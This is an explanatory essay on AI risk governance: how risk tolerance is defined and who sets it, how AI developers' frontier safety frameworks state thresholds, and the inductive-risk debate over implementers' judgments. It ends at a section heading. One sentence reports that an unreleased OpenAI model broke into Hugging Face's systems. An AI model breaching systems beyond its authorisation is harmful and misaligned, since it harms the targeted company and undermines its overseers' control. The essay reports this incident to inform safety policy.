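# Who Sets Risk Tolerance and Who Implements Safety Controls in AI Development

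## Risk appetite, risk tolerance and the idea of separate roles

A company that develops advanced AI models has to decide how much risk of serious harm it will accept, and to build and run the tests, safeguards and reviews that keep its models within that limit. Senior executives usually answer for the limit, while researchers and engineers do most of the work of applying it. Banks, factories and hospitals have long divided responsibility for risk in this way. The division assumes that a person can apply a limit on risk without also deciding how much risk to take.

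A release decision brings all the parties together. Suppose a company has finished training a model that might help someone attack computer networks, and it wants to sell access. The work divides roughly like this:

- The safety team tests what the model can do, builds safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests, and reports what it found.
- Executives read the report and decide whether to release the model, strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. They also approve the written policy that contains the limit.
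- The board of directors oversees the executives, sometimes through a committee for safety.
- An outside auditor or evaluator, if the company has engaged one, repeats some of the tests or checks that the company followed its own policy.
- A regulator, where the law provides for one, sets requirements or enforces commitments that companies wrote for themselves.

Companies vary a good deal in how they follow this pattern. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the published safety policies of five developers with international standards on risk. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide together whether certain safeguards suffice. Anthropic then shares its plans with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. At OpenAI, an internal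 Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence on severe risks and makes recommendations to leadership, and the board's Safety and Security Committee has an oversight role. Microsoft assigns responsibility to executive officers and Google to a council. Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to fit these roles to different kinds of company, and most of the policies don't make clear whether the people responsible will get the resources they need.

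### The basic terms

Risk appetite is the broad amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. Risk tolerance is the specific limit on a given risk that the organisation says it will not exceed. An AI company might have a large appetite for the risk that its model gives clumsy or mistaken answers but almost none for the risk that the model helps someone build a weapon, and the limit it sets on the weapons risk is a tolerance.

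A control is any measure that keeps a risk within the limit, such as a test, a misuse filter, a security measure or a release review. Implementers are the people and bodies that design, run or check controls, whether or not they help set the limit. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Risk acceptance is the recorded decision that the residual risk is low enough to go ahead. The risk owner is the named person who is accountable for a risk and has the authority to accept it.

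Much of this vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints ISO's list of terms in full. ISO notes that controls do not always have the effect that people intend or assume, and that residual risk can include risks that nobody has identified. So an executive who accepts the residual risk of a new model accepts something that no one has fully described. ISO also defines a risk owner slightly differently from the definition above, as a person or entity with the accountability and authority to *manage* a risk. That could be the executive who signs the release or the head of the team that runs the safeguards.

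ISO defines risk tolerance as the readiness of an organisation or any "interested party" (anyone a decision affects) to bear residual risk in order to achieve objectives. People outside an AI company can therefore have their own risk tolerance, and the definition includes no rule for cases where theirs is lower than the company's.

Accountants use the word differently. COSO, a US body sponsored by five accounting, auditing and finance associations, publishes a widely used framework for managing risk across a whole company. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), written for COSO, defines tolerance as the acceptable variation around a specific objective. In one example, a hospital aims to see every emergency patient within two hours but accepts that, 5% of the time, patients whose lives are not in danger may wait up to four. In another, a maker of engineered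 wood aims for one flaw per 1,000 board feet, but its production staff may let that rise to 1.5 if cheaper materials save at least 10%. In this usage, appetite is the hard limit and tolerance is the flexibility operating units have. GARP, a professional association for risk managers, treats tolerance as something senior leaders already hold and the company's appetite statements should reflect. The statement "the board sets the tolerance" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on the definition used.

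ISO defines "risk" in two ways. Its general guidelines define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad, while its guide for safety standards defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out this difference and gives the safety guide priority for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Under the general definition, harm to strangers counts only so far as the company, or the law, has made their safety one of the company's objectives.

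### Who sets the limit in the general frameworks

ISO 31000, ISO's guidelines for managing risk, uses the term "risk criteria" instead of "appetite" and "tolerance". In the British edition, BSI's *Risk management* (2018), top management is accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies, such as boards, are accountable for overseeing how managers do it. Both should establish how much and what type of risk the organisation may take. In COSO's more detailed division of work, management articulates the appetite with the board's review and concurrence, then sets tolerances for individual units, and operating staff carry them out. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) likewise describes a board that reviews, challenges and concurs with management on appetite, so the board can object to a limit but does not write it.

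The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied the same general approach to AI. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST explains that the framework can help an organisation prioritise risks but "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST says organisations should follow any limits already set by laws, sector rules or professional guidelines. If there are none, each organisation should define its own reasonable tolerance, and can then use the framework to manage risk against it.

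NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) asks organisations to determine and document their risk tolerances, and executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk. It says that an organisation should show, before deploying a system, that the system's residual risk does not exceed its tolerance. Regular assessments should involve independent assessors or experts who were not front-line developers of the system. A company with a very lax tolerance could follow all of these steps. It could even consult fewer outsiders, because NIST makes some outside consultation depend on the organisation's risk tolerance.

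In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), NIST advises that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risks sufficiently. But the framework is voluntary, so in practice the company decides what counts as sufficient. NIST also acknowledges that where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance for AI, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable. This is a serious limitation for the most capable models, because their worst harms have little or no track record from which to estimate a probability. The framework is being revised, and the changes the White House requested in July 2025 include removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, none of which bears on tolerance.

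### Where the idea of separation comes from

The best-known argument for separating the measurement of risk from decisions about it concerns toxic chemicals. In the early 1980s, US agencies faced repeated disputes over whether particular substances caused cancer and how strictly to regulate them. A committee looked for ways to base those rules on the best available science. Its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), is known in the field as the Red Book.

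The committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management. The National Academies Press' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* sets out four steps in assessment. Hazard identification determines whether exposure to a substance can cause harm, dose-response assessment determines how the harm changes with the dose, exposure assessment estimates how much of the substance people encounter, and risk characterisation combines these findings into an estimate of the risk. Management means weighing policy alternatives and choosing one. A toxicologist might estimate that a solvent will cause three extra cancers in a million people. The head of the agency then decides whether three is too many, taking account of costs and the law, and can be held accountable for that choice. North (1993), in *Relationship of Workshop to NRC's 1983 Red Book Report*, describes the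 elements of the scheme as a bridge between science and policy. The US Environmental Protection Agency adopted the scheme's principles and, according to its own history, still uses them.

The Red Book committee wanted agencies to keep risk assessment and risk management distinct in their thinking and documents, but it did not want to put assessors in a separate institution. Later users often remember the book as stricter than this. The committee also saw that assessors have to fill gaps in the science with assumptions, for instance when they extrapolate from high doses in rats to low doses in people, and that deciding how cautious an assumption to choose is partly a matter of policy. It therefore wanted agencies to write guidelines for such assumptions in advance.

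In 1996 the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, softened the distinction further in *Understanding Risk*. Its committee argued that analysis and deliberation should inform each other from the start, and that the people affected by a decision should help frame the questions. A technically sound assessment can still fail to address the questions those people have.

When the scheme moves from chemicals to AI companies, the assessor and the decision-maker are no longer public officials, and both work for the firm that earns money from the release. The vocabulary has also changed. ISO counts risk evaluation, which determines whether a risk is acceptable or tolerable, as part of risk assessment. A safety team that does a risk assessment in ISO's sense therefore makes a judgment about acceptability that the Red Book would have left to managers.

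### Reasons for keeping the roles apart

Legitimacy is the most far-reaching reason for separating the roles. NIST observes that residual risk falls directly on users and on affected individuals and communities. Few of them had any part in choosing the limit. A safety engineer may know more than anyone else about how a model fails, but that gives the engineer no special standing to decide how much danger other people should live with. The same objection applies to a chief executive, so it supports taking the decision away from engineers and may well support taking it away from the company too. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to draw on public input, for example through panels of people with different interests at stake.

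Commercial pressure is another reason to separate the roles. People whose pay or standing depends on a launch have an incentive to interpret ambiguous test results favourably. NIST recommends independent review partly because it can reduce internal biases and conflicts of interest, and Rittenberg and Martens suggest that boards ask whether pay schemes encourage managers to take more risk than the organisation wants. Companies in many industries respond with the three lines model, which separates the people who manage a risk from those who oversee them and from internal audit. Setting the risk limit before test results arrive also gives some protection, because executives cannot then quietly adjust it to fit the results. ISO recommends setting criteria at the start of an assessment, but it also expects organisations to review and amend them, which a company in a hurry could use to loosen its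 limits.

Separating the roles also helps with accountability. Rittenberg and Martens trace part of the 2008 financial crisis to firms that had set objectives without stating their risk appetite or identifying who was responsible when the firm took risks. With separate roles, an investigator can at least ask separately whether the limit was too loose and whether the controls failed to keep risk within it.

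Separating the roles has a drawback, though, because people who receive a limit without the reasoning behind it may apply it badly or not at all. The same guidance describes an aerospace supplier that lost money after one of its divisions ignored a company policy, because the division did not fully understand that the policy was there to reduce a significant risk.

### Three views of what implementers can do

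If a company has different people set the risk limit and run the safety controls, what can those running the controls do with a limit they did not set?

On one view, which we can call pure application, the people who implement safety controls can apply a risk tolerance without making any choice about acceptable risk. General risk frameworks seem to support this view. COSO's (2013) guidance on internal control treats setting risk tolerance as a precondition of control, not a part of it, and ISO describes risk evaluation as comparing results with criteria. The view is most convincing when the limit and the measurement share a unit. For example, an inspector with a target of one flaw per 1,000 board feet can count flaws. AI developers rarely have a shared unit. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, most state their limits as model capabilities, which are proxies for the likelihood and severity of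 harm, so somebody still has to judge what a test score implies about the world.

On a more modest view, bounded delegation, implementers must make some choices about risk, but a company can delegate those choices, set bounds on them and record them. The wood manufacturer's rule does this by letting staff accept more flaws, but only up to a stated number and only for a stated saving. BSI's text of ISO 31000 takes a similar approach. It calls for analysts to document their assumptions, exclusions and the limitations of their techniques, and to communicate these to decision makers. Implicit risk decisions threaten this arrangement. These are technical or procedural choices that change how much risk the company accepts without anyone recording them as decisions about risk. A team may make one when it spends two days trying to break a safeguard although it could have spent twenty.

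On the stronger ownership view, whoever runs the controls in effect owns the risk tolerance and should therefore hold it formally. If the implementers' choices largely determine the residual risk, and only they understand the controls well enough to know what remains, then an executive who signs off is ratifying a decision the implementers have already made. On this view, it is better to give them the authority openly, along with the accountability that ISO attaches to a risk owner. The drawback is that safety staff would decide how much danger the public should bear, without a public mandate, and would directly face the pressure to launch.

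The disagreement is partly empirical, because each view implies a different result when two competent teams receive the same model and the same written limit. If pure application is right, the teams will reach the same verdict. If bounded delegation is right, they might differ, but someone reading their records could find the choice that caused the difference, and an executive could overrule it before release. If the ownership view is right, the difference will come from choices too numerous or too technical for anyone above the teams to review in time. Which view is right could easily vary from one limit to the next, because a rule about which employees may copy a model's files leaves much less to judge than a rule against "severe" harm.

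## How an AI company states the risk it will accept

A company's wording of a limit strongly affects how much judgment is left to the people who apply it. Limits on severe harm usually take one of two forms. A risk threshold specifies a probability and a severity of harm. A company might write that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A capability threshold specifies something a model can do, such as guiding a person with a basic science degree through the production of a known biological weapon. Once a model can do it, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Companies use capabilities as a proxy for risk because testers can check what a model does far more easily than they can estimate how many people it will hurt.

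AI developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define those thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and responding to the results. The research organisation METR lists twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

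### Using one threshold to set the other

Older industries often state risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

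Koessler and colleagues advise AI companies to use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm. It uses the risk model to set a capability threshold, the point at which the risk would exceed the limit, and to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down. When a new AI model is ready, the company relies mainly on comparing its test results with the capability threshold, so the decision doesn't depend on a new estimate of deaths or damage. US nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate.

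The advice rests on three arguments for stating a level of risk. Doing so makes the limit harder to adjust once test results arrive, lets a company spend its safety budget consistently across different dangers, and avoids tying the company to one safeguard that may turn out to be the wrong one.

The arguments against risk thresholds are mostly about estimation. Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a company that must stay below a number has an incentive to produce a low estimate. General-purpose models also have large benefits, so somebody has to decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

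A company can also game a capability threshold by testing half-heartedly, but another team can repeat a capability test, which makes it much easier to check than an expert's estimate of a very rare event. A capability threshold on its own gives no reason for where it is set. A company that skips the first step can name the capabilities that alarm it without being able to say how much risk it accepts just below the threshold.

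### From a tolerance to a target for safeguards

The research organisation SaferAI has proposed a stricter link between the limit and the controls. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a risk tolerance, preferably expressed as probability times severity per year. Where severity is hard to quantify, the paper proposes describing a scenario and capping its probability, such as a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

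The company then translates the tolerance into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a sign that safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter stops. Each pair forms a rule that if the model reaches a set score, the safeguards must reach a set level. If the safeguards can't reach that level, the company stops development until they can.

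The risk model connects the pair to the tolerance. Campos and colleagues suggest building it partly from expert surveys. For example, a panel might identify the hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large US company by 10 percentage points. Scores on a test made up of such tasks can then be related to real-world risk.

Any two of the three quantities (the tolerance, the danger score and the safeguard level) determine the third. A company that chooses a danger score and a safeguard level therefore implies a tolerance, even if it never writes one down. Campos and colleagues say that AI developers set their tolerance this way, through their choice of safeguards and in a form that most outsiders can't understand. If so, the engineers who pick the safeguard level are implicitly deciding how much risk the whole company accepts.

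### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, but a company would need to follow the same steps. Suppose society will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that AI models help someone cause a mass-casualty event, and that twenty models are capable of helping. Splitting the limit equally gives each model a limit of 5 in a million per year.

Suppose that experts expect 0.5 serious attempts a year to misuse each model, and that each attempt has a 2% chance of success without safeguards. The model would then contribute 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, or a 1% chance per year. To reduce this to 0.000005, the safeguards can fail in at most 0.0005 of attempts, or 1 in 2,000.

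A safeguards team could work towards that target, although it is only as good as the inputs. If an unblocked attempt succeeds 10% of the time instead of 2%, the permitted failure rate drops to 1 in 10,000. People can at least argue about that figure with evidence. No experiment could show that twenty models ought to have equal shares, and other ways of dividing the same limit give very different targets:

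| How the limit is divided | Share for one model, per year | Safeguards may fail at most |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among 20 models | 5 in a million | 1 time in 2,000 |
| Equally among 5 developers, for a developer with one model | 20 in a million | 1 time in 500 |
| Equally among 5 developers, for a developer with eight models | 2.5 in a million | 1 time in 4,000 |
| Every model may use the whole limit | 100 in a million | 1 time in 100 |

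The last row shows what happens if every developer treats the limit for society as its own. All twenty models meet that limit, but their combined risk is about 1 in 500 per year, twenty times what society agreed to. The strictest target in the table is forty times tighter than the loosest, so choosing the sharing rule means choosing a risk tolerance, even though a safety team could easily mistake it for a routine calculation.

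### What developers publish

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, gives figures for the severity of harm but not for its acceptable probability. The harms it covers include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in property damage or losses. OpenAI says that it also considers probability and that it won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but a reader can't tell whether a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of such an incident would stop a release.

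The framework relies mainly on tiers of capability. A model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack from a high-level goal. The decision about whether a model has reached a tier draws on test scores but also "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

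OpenAI leans towards caution in some respects. It treats what testers get a model to do as the minimum the model is capable of, and it has treated models as past a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they were. It also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what might undermine that reasoning.

OpenAI also has an older document, the *Preparedness Framework*, which describes its own approach and can go beyond what the law requires. Under this framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" threshold, the same condition also applies during development.

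OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that its Astra model had reached that level for cybersecurity and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In one set of tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't state what refusal rate would have been too low. Refusals are one of several layers of protection, so the remaining 8.5% is not the failure rate of the whole system. The capability threshold showed only that Astra needed stronger safeguards, and the decision to release it depended on what "sufficiently" meant.

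That wording may change. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the framework dates from December 2023, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the document no longer fits the systems it is building.

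Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". DeepMind considers a model below every level acceptable because it shouldn't be able to contribute much to a severe harm. A model that reaches a level for misuse is acceptable for public release if safeguards have brought the residual risk "to an acceptable level", which is a circular definition. DeepMind lists factors to consider, including how well the safeguards work and how widely it will release the model, and acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

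The framework also uses two baselines. DeepMind defines its misuse levels by the harm a model would add to a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may take account of other companies' public models. If those are similarly capable and have few safeguards, DeepMind reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. So DeepMind can accept the risk of releasing a model that is dangerous by the first baseline. It also recommends against the highest levels of security for models at the cyber level, openly citing "costs to innovation" as one reason. It thereby accepts some risk that these models will be stolen in exchange for faster work.

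The 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* starts from a list of catastrophic scenarios. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of them if it could not mitigate the risk. "Uniquely" again means relative to what people could already do by other means. Meta also said it would not release a model that would significantly help bring about a scenario but not fully enable it.

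xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, stated limits as test scores in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test in which prompts put a model under pressure to lie. Because the limit and the measurement share a unit here, two competent teams should usually agree on whether a model has passed. But a pass mark says very little about harm without a risk model to connect the two, and a company could meet a 1 in 20 limit exactly while taking a risk that it never estimated.

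### Anthropic and marginal risk

Anthropic once promised to keep the danger from its models below a fixed level, though it didn't quantify that level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy tied levels of capability to required safeguards, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

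The company gave up that approach in February 2026. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". But its main reason was competition. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't commit to meeting the industry-wide standard alone.

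This allows decisions based on marginal risk, meaning the risk a company adds beyond what other developers already create. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively low, given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic finds that the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its reports must still assess the absolute risk remaining from each threat, and a case that relies heavily on marginal risk needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

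The illustrative calculation shows why this change matters. Its twenty models together attract ten attempts a year. Suppose attackers pick from whatever models are available, so the total stays at ten however many models exist. A twenty-first model with the same safeguards then draws some attempts away from the others and adds no risk. This is true whether safeguards fail 1 time in 2,000 or no model has any safeguards, even though in the second case the world should expect one catastrophe every five years. Every developer can correctly say that its own model makes no difference, while the total risk remains unchanged.

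The same example supports Anthropic's argument, though. If a developer withdrew one of the twenty models, the attackers would use another, so the withdrawal would save nobody. A single company can sensibly use marginal analysis to predict the effect of its own restraint, but the method can't keep the total risk within a limit. It also does the least to justify the risk a company takes with a clearly superior model, because attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. In one such case, where Anthropic has a model capable of largely automating AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it has committed to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

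A marginal standard also makes the safety team's job harder. The team has to assess other companies' safeguards as well as its own, because the least careful developer can in effect loosen everyone else's limit by releasing a poorly protected model.

Opinions differ on how large a break this was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the day of the change, an Anthropic employee pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi described the new reports as an attempt to be candid even when a model is risky in absolute terms but adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

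Anthropic also sets a much higher severity threshold than OpenAI does in its legal framework. It uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses the lower legal thresholds in separate documents. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions. Two companies can therefore both promise to control catastrophic risk but mean harms that differ in size by a factor of many thousands.

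### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed comparison of these documents. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, the reasoning behind it and a suggested improvement.

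The twelve companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without measurable conditions. They also found that several companies judged risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry.

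A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of that gain would come from governance, where the best practices combined would score 75%. They would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting a tolerance. Companies could improve their committees and audits a good deal by copying one another, but they would learn much less about how much risk to accept.

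Stelling and colleagues carried out the study at SaferAI and took their criteria from SaferAI's own scheme, so the criteria give a low score to a company that prefers a different approach. They assessed written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. The study came out before the 2026 frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which still do not give a number for the acceptable probability of catastrophe.

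### A limit of zero

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly stated a much stricter limit than his company's written one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman told the Council in September that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He added that companies should not train models unless they can make a strong case that the models will stay under human control.

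Taken literally, a tolerance of zero would rule out almost any capable model. In the illustrative calculation, it would require safeguards that never fail, which no test can demonstrate. Three weeks before the speech, OpenAI had judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so it accepted the remaining risk. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also allows OpenAI to deploy a model when the residual risk from loss of control falls within acceptable levels. This matters because Altman may have had larger harms in mind than an incident with 51 deaths, since the dangers he described were losing control of the future to AI and concentrating power in too few hands.

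His demand for a strong case is easier to apply than a limit of zero, and it is close to the standard Anthropic recommends for the industry. It leaves reviewers to decide how strong the case has to be.

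## Why applying a limit requires further judgements about acceptable risk

Suppose an AI company's policy forbids releasing any model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and the model fails to do this in every test the safety team runs. The policy doesn't settle whether those failures are enough evidence that the model lacks the ability, so the team has to decide. Philosophers of science have argued since the late 1940s over whether anyone can make that kind of decision without also judging how much harm is acceptable.

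### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments in scientific reasoning itself, as well as in choosing which problems to study. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more confidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

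Following a statistical convention still requires a judgment about acceptable risk. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts a 1 in 20 chance of reporting an effect when there is none. Rudner pointed out that the customary levels have no firm theoretical basis. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the problem in that form.

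Rudner wrote about the point at which a scientist accepts a conclusion. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Inductive risk, a term she takes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas finds the same risk of error in choosing a method, classifying data and interpreting results, using examples from research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

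A toxicologist who sets a strict standard for statistical significance raises fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to regulation that costs industry too much, while missed effects leave the public exposed. With a fixed number of animals, the toxicologist can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A larger study would reduce both, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

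Classifying the data was no simpler. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in 1978 that became central to dioxin regulation. Pathologists re-examined its slides of rat liver in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and the three tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed so often that they voted, with four votes counting as a consensus. Their reading led to a looser standard in Maine. A pathologist who treats borderline growths as harmless rather than as cancer accepts more risk to the public in exchange for less risk of needless regulation. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved this, because they could have recognised the higher doses from the visible liver damage.

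Scientists also disagreed about what the results meant. Rats on the lowest dose showed no significant increase in tumours, which some took as evidence of a safe dose. Others replied that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal one extra cancer per hundred animals, an effect that would matter in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the US.

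The Red Book committee had wanted agencies to settle such assumptions in advance. Douglas adds that scientists take many such risks at stages that public decision-makers never see, so leaving the value judgments to those decision-makers doesn't work.

Douglas also limits the argument. Values can affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but they are not evidence, and wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. Scientists also need not weigh the consequences of error if the chance of error is negligible or an error would affect nobody outside the field. Her argument supports a safety team that demands more proof because the possible harm is severe, but not one that reads an ambiguous result as reassuring because a launch is close.

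### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

If accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, perhaps experts should report only probabilities. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that the scientist's proper job is to assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test for active virus. The evidence might justify giving it to a pet monkey but not to a child, so a single verdict on the batch would serve either the vet or the doctor badly, while a probability would be useful to both. Similarly, one estimate of what an AI model can do could inform separate decisions about releasing it publicly and offering it to a few vetted customers.

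Rudner had already answered this by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and must have thought the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he conceded that the difficulties with his view might be fatal.

Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, describe how other people's priorities affect a probability estimate in practice. Scientists who study a complicated system usually can't calculate a probability from everything they know, so they use a simplified model. The people who build the model make it accurate where accuracy matters most to them or their funders, such as rainfall in their own country, and tolerate errors elsewhere. With other priorities, they would have built a different model and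 might have reached a different probability from the same knowledge. Parker and Winsberg accept that people can avoid this in some simple cases. Counting how often an AI model completes a fixed task is fairly close to a simple case, but estimating the yearly chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe is far from one.

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, offers a more flexible version of Jeffrey's reply. Experts who can't support a precise probability can instead give a range, show how the result changes under different assumptions, or say only that an outcome is possible. Similar guidance from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, distinguishes six levels of understanding, from a poorly known process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each. Betz argues that experts can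 keep weakening a finding until it is as certain as the fact that coal burns. The remaining doubt is then too small to affect any decision, so nobody has to judge how bad an error would be.

A finding can become too vague to be useful long before it becomes that certain. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* (Ward and Creel, 2024) gives the example of a forecast that the average surface temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century. Ward and Creel also report the objection that experts can be uncertain even about what is possible. A safety team could truthfully report that a new model may or may not help with cyberattacks, but executives would learn nothing from it.

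Advisers often can't choose the form of their answer. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate results. A safety team is in this position when a release procedure requires a yes-or-no answer on whether a model has reached a threshold. *Inductive Risk*, a survey of the debate, says the argument from inductive risk has less force where experts can acceptably withhold judgment. But if a safety team answers "we can't tell", the company must still treat the model as either dangerous or safe, and whichever default it uses is a decision about risk.

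Philosophers and risk analysts still disagree about how far such judgements can be avoided. MacGillivray (2019) defends a value-neutral form of risk assessment, in which analysts describe uncertainty formally and values enter through explicit criteria for the decision. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) replies that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

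Jeffrey and Betz have a good answer to Rudner's original argument. A safety team can give executives the number of attempts, the number of successes and the main assumptions, and let them decide whether the model is safe enough. Jeffrey and Betz's answer to Douglas is weaker, because a team chooses its tasks, its time limit and its way of grading a partial success before it has any number to report. It can show the effect of varying some of these choices, but not all of them. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* takes a similar middle position, arguing that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where choices of method add little further uncertainty and people are unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand the reported uncertainty. A company with a launch date may have trouble meeting either condition.

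### Setting a misuse filter

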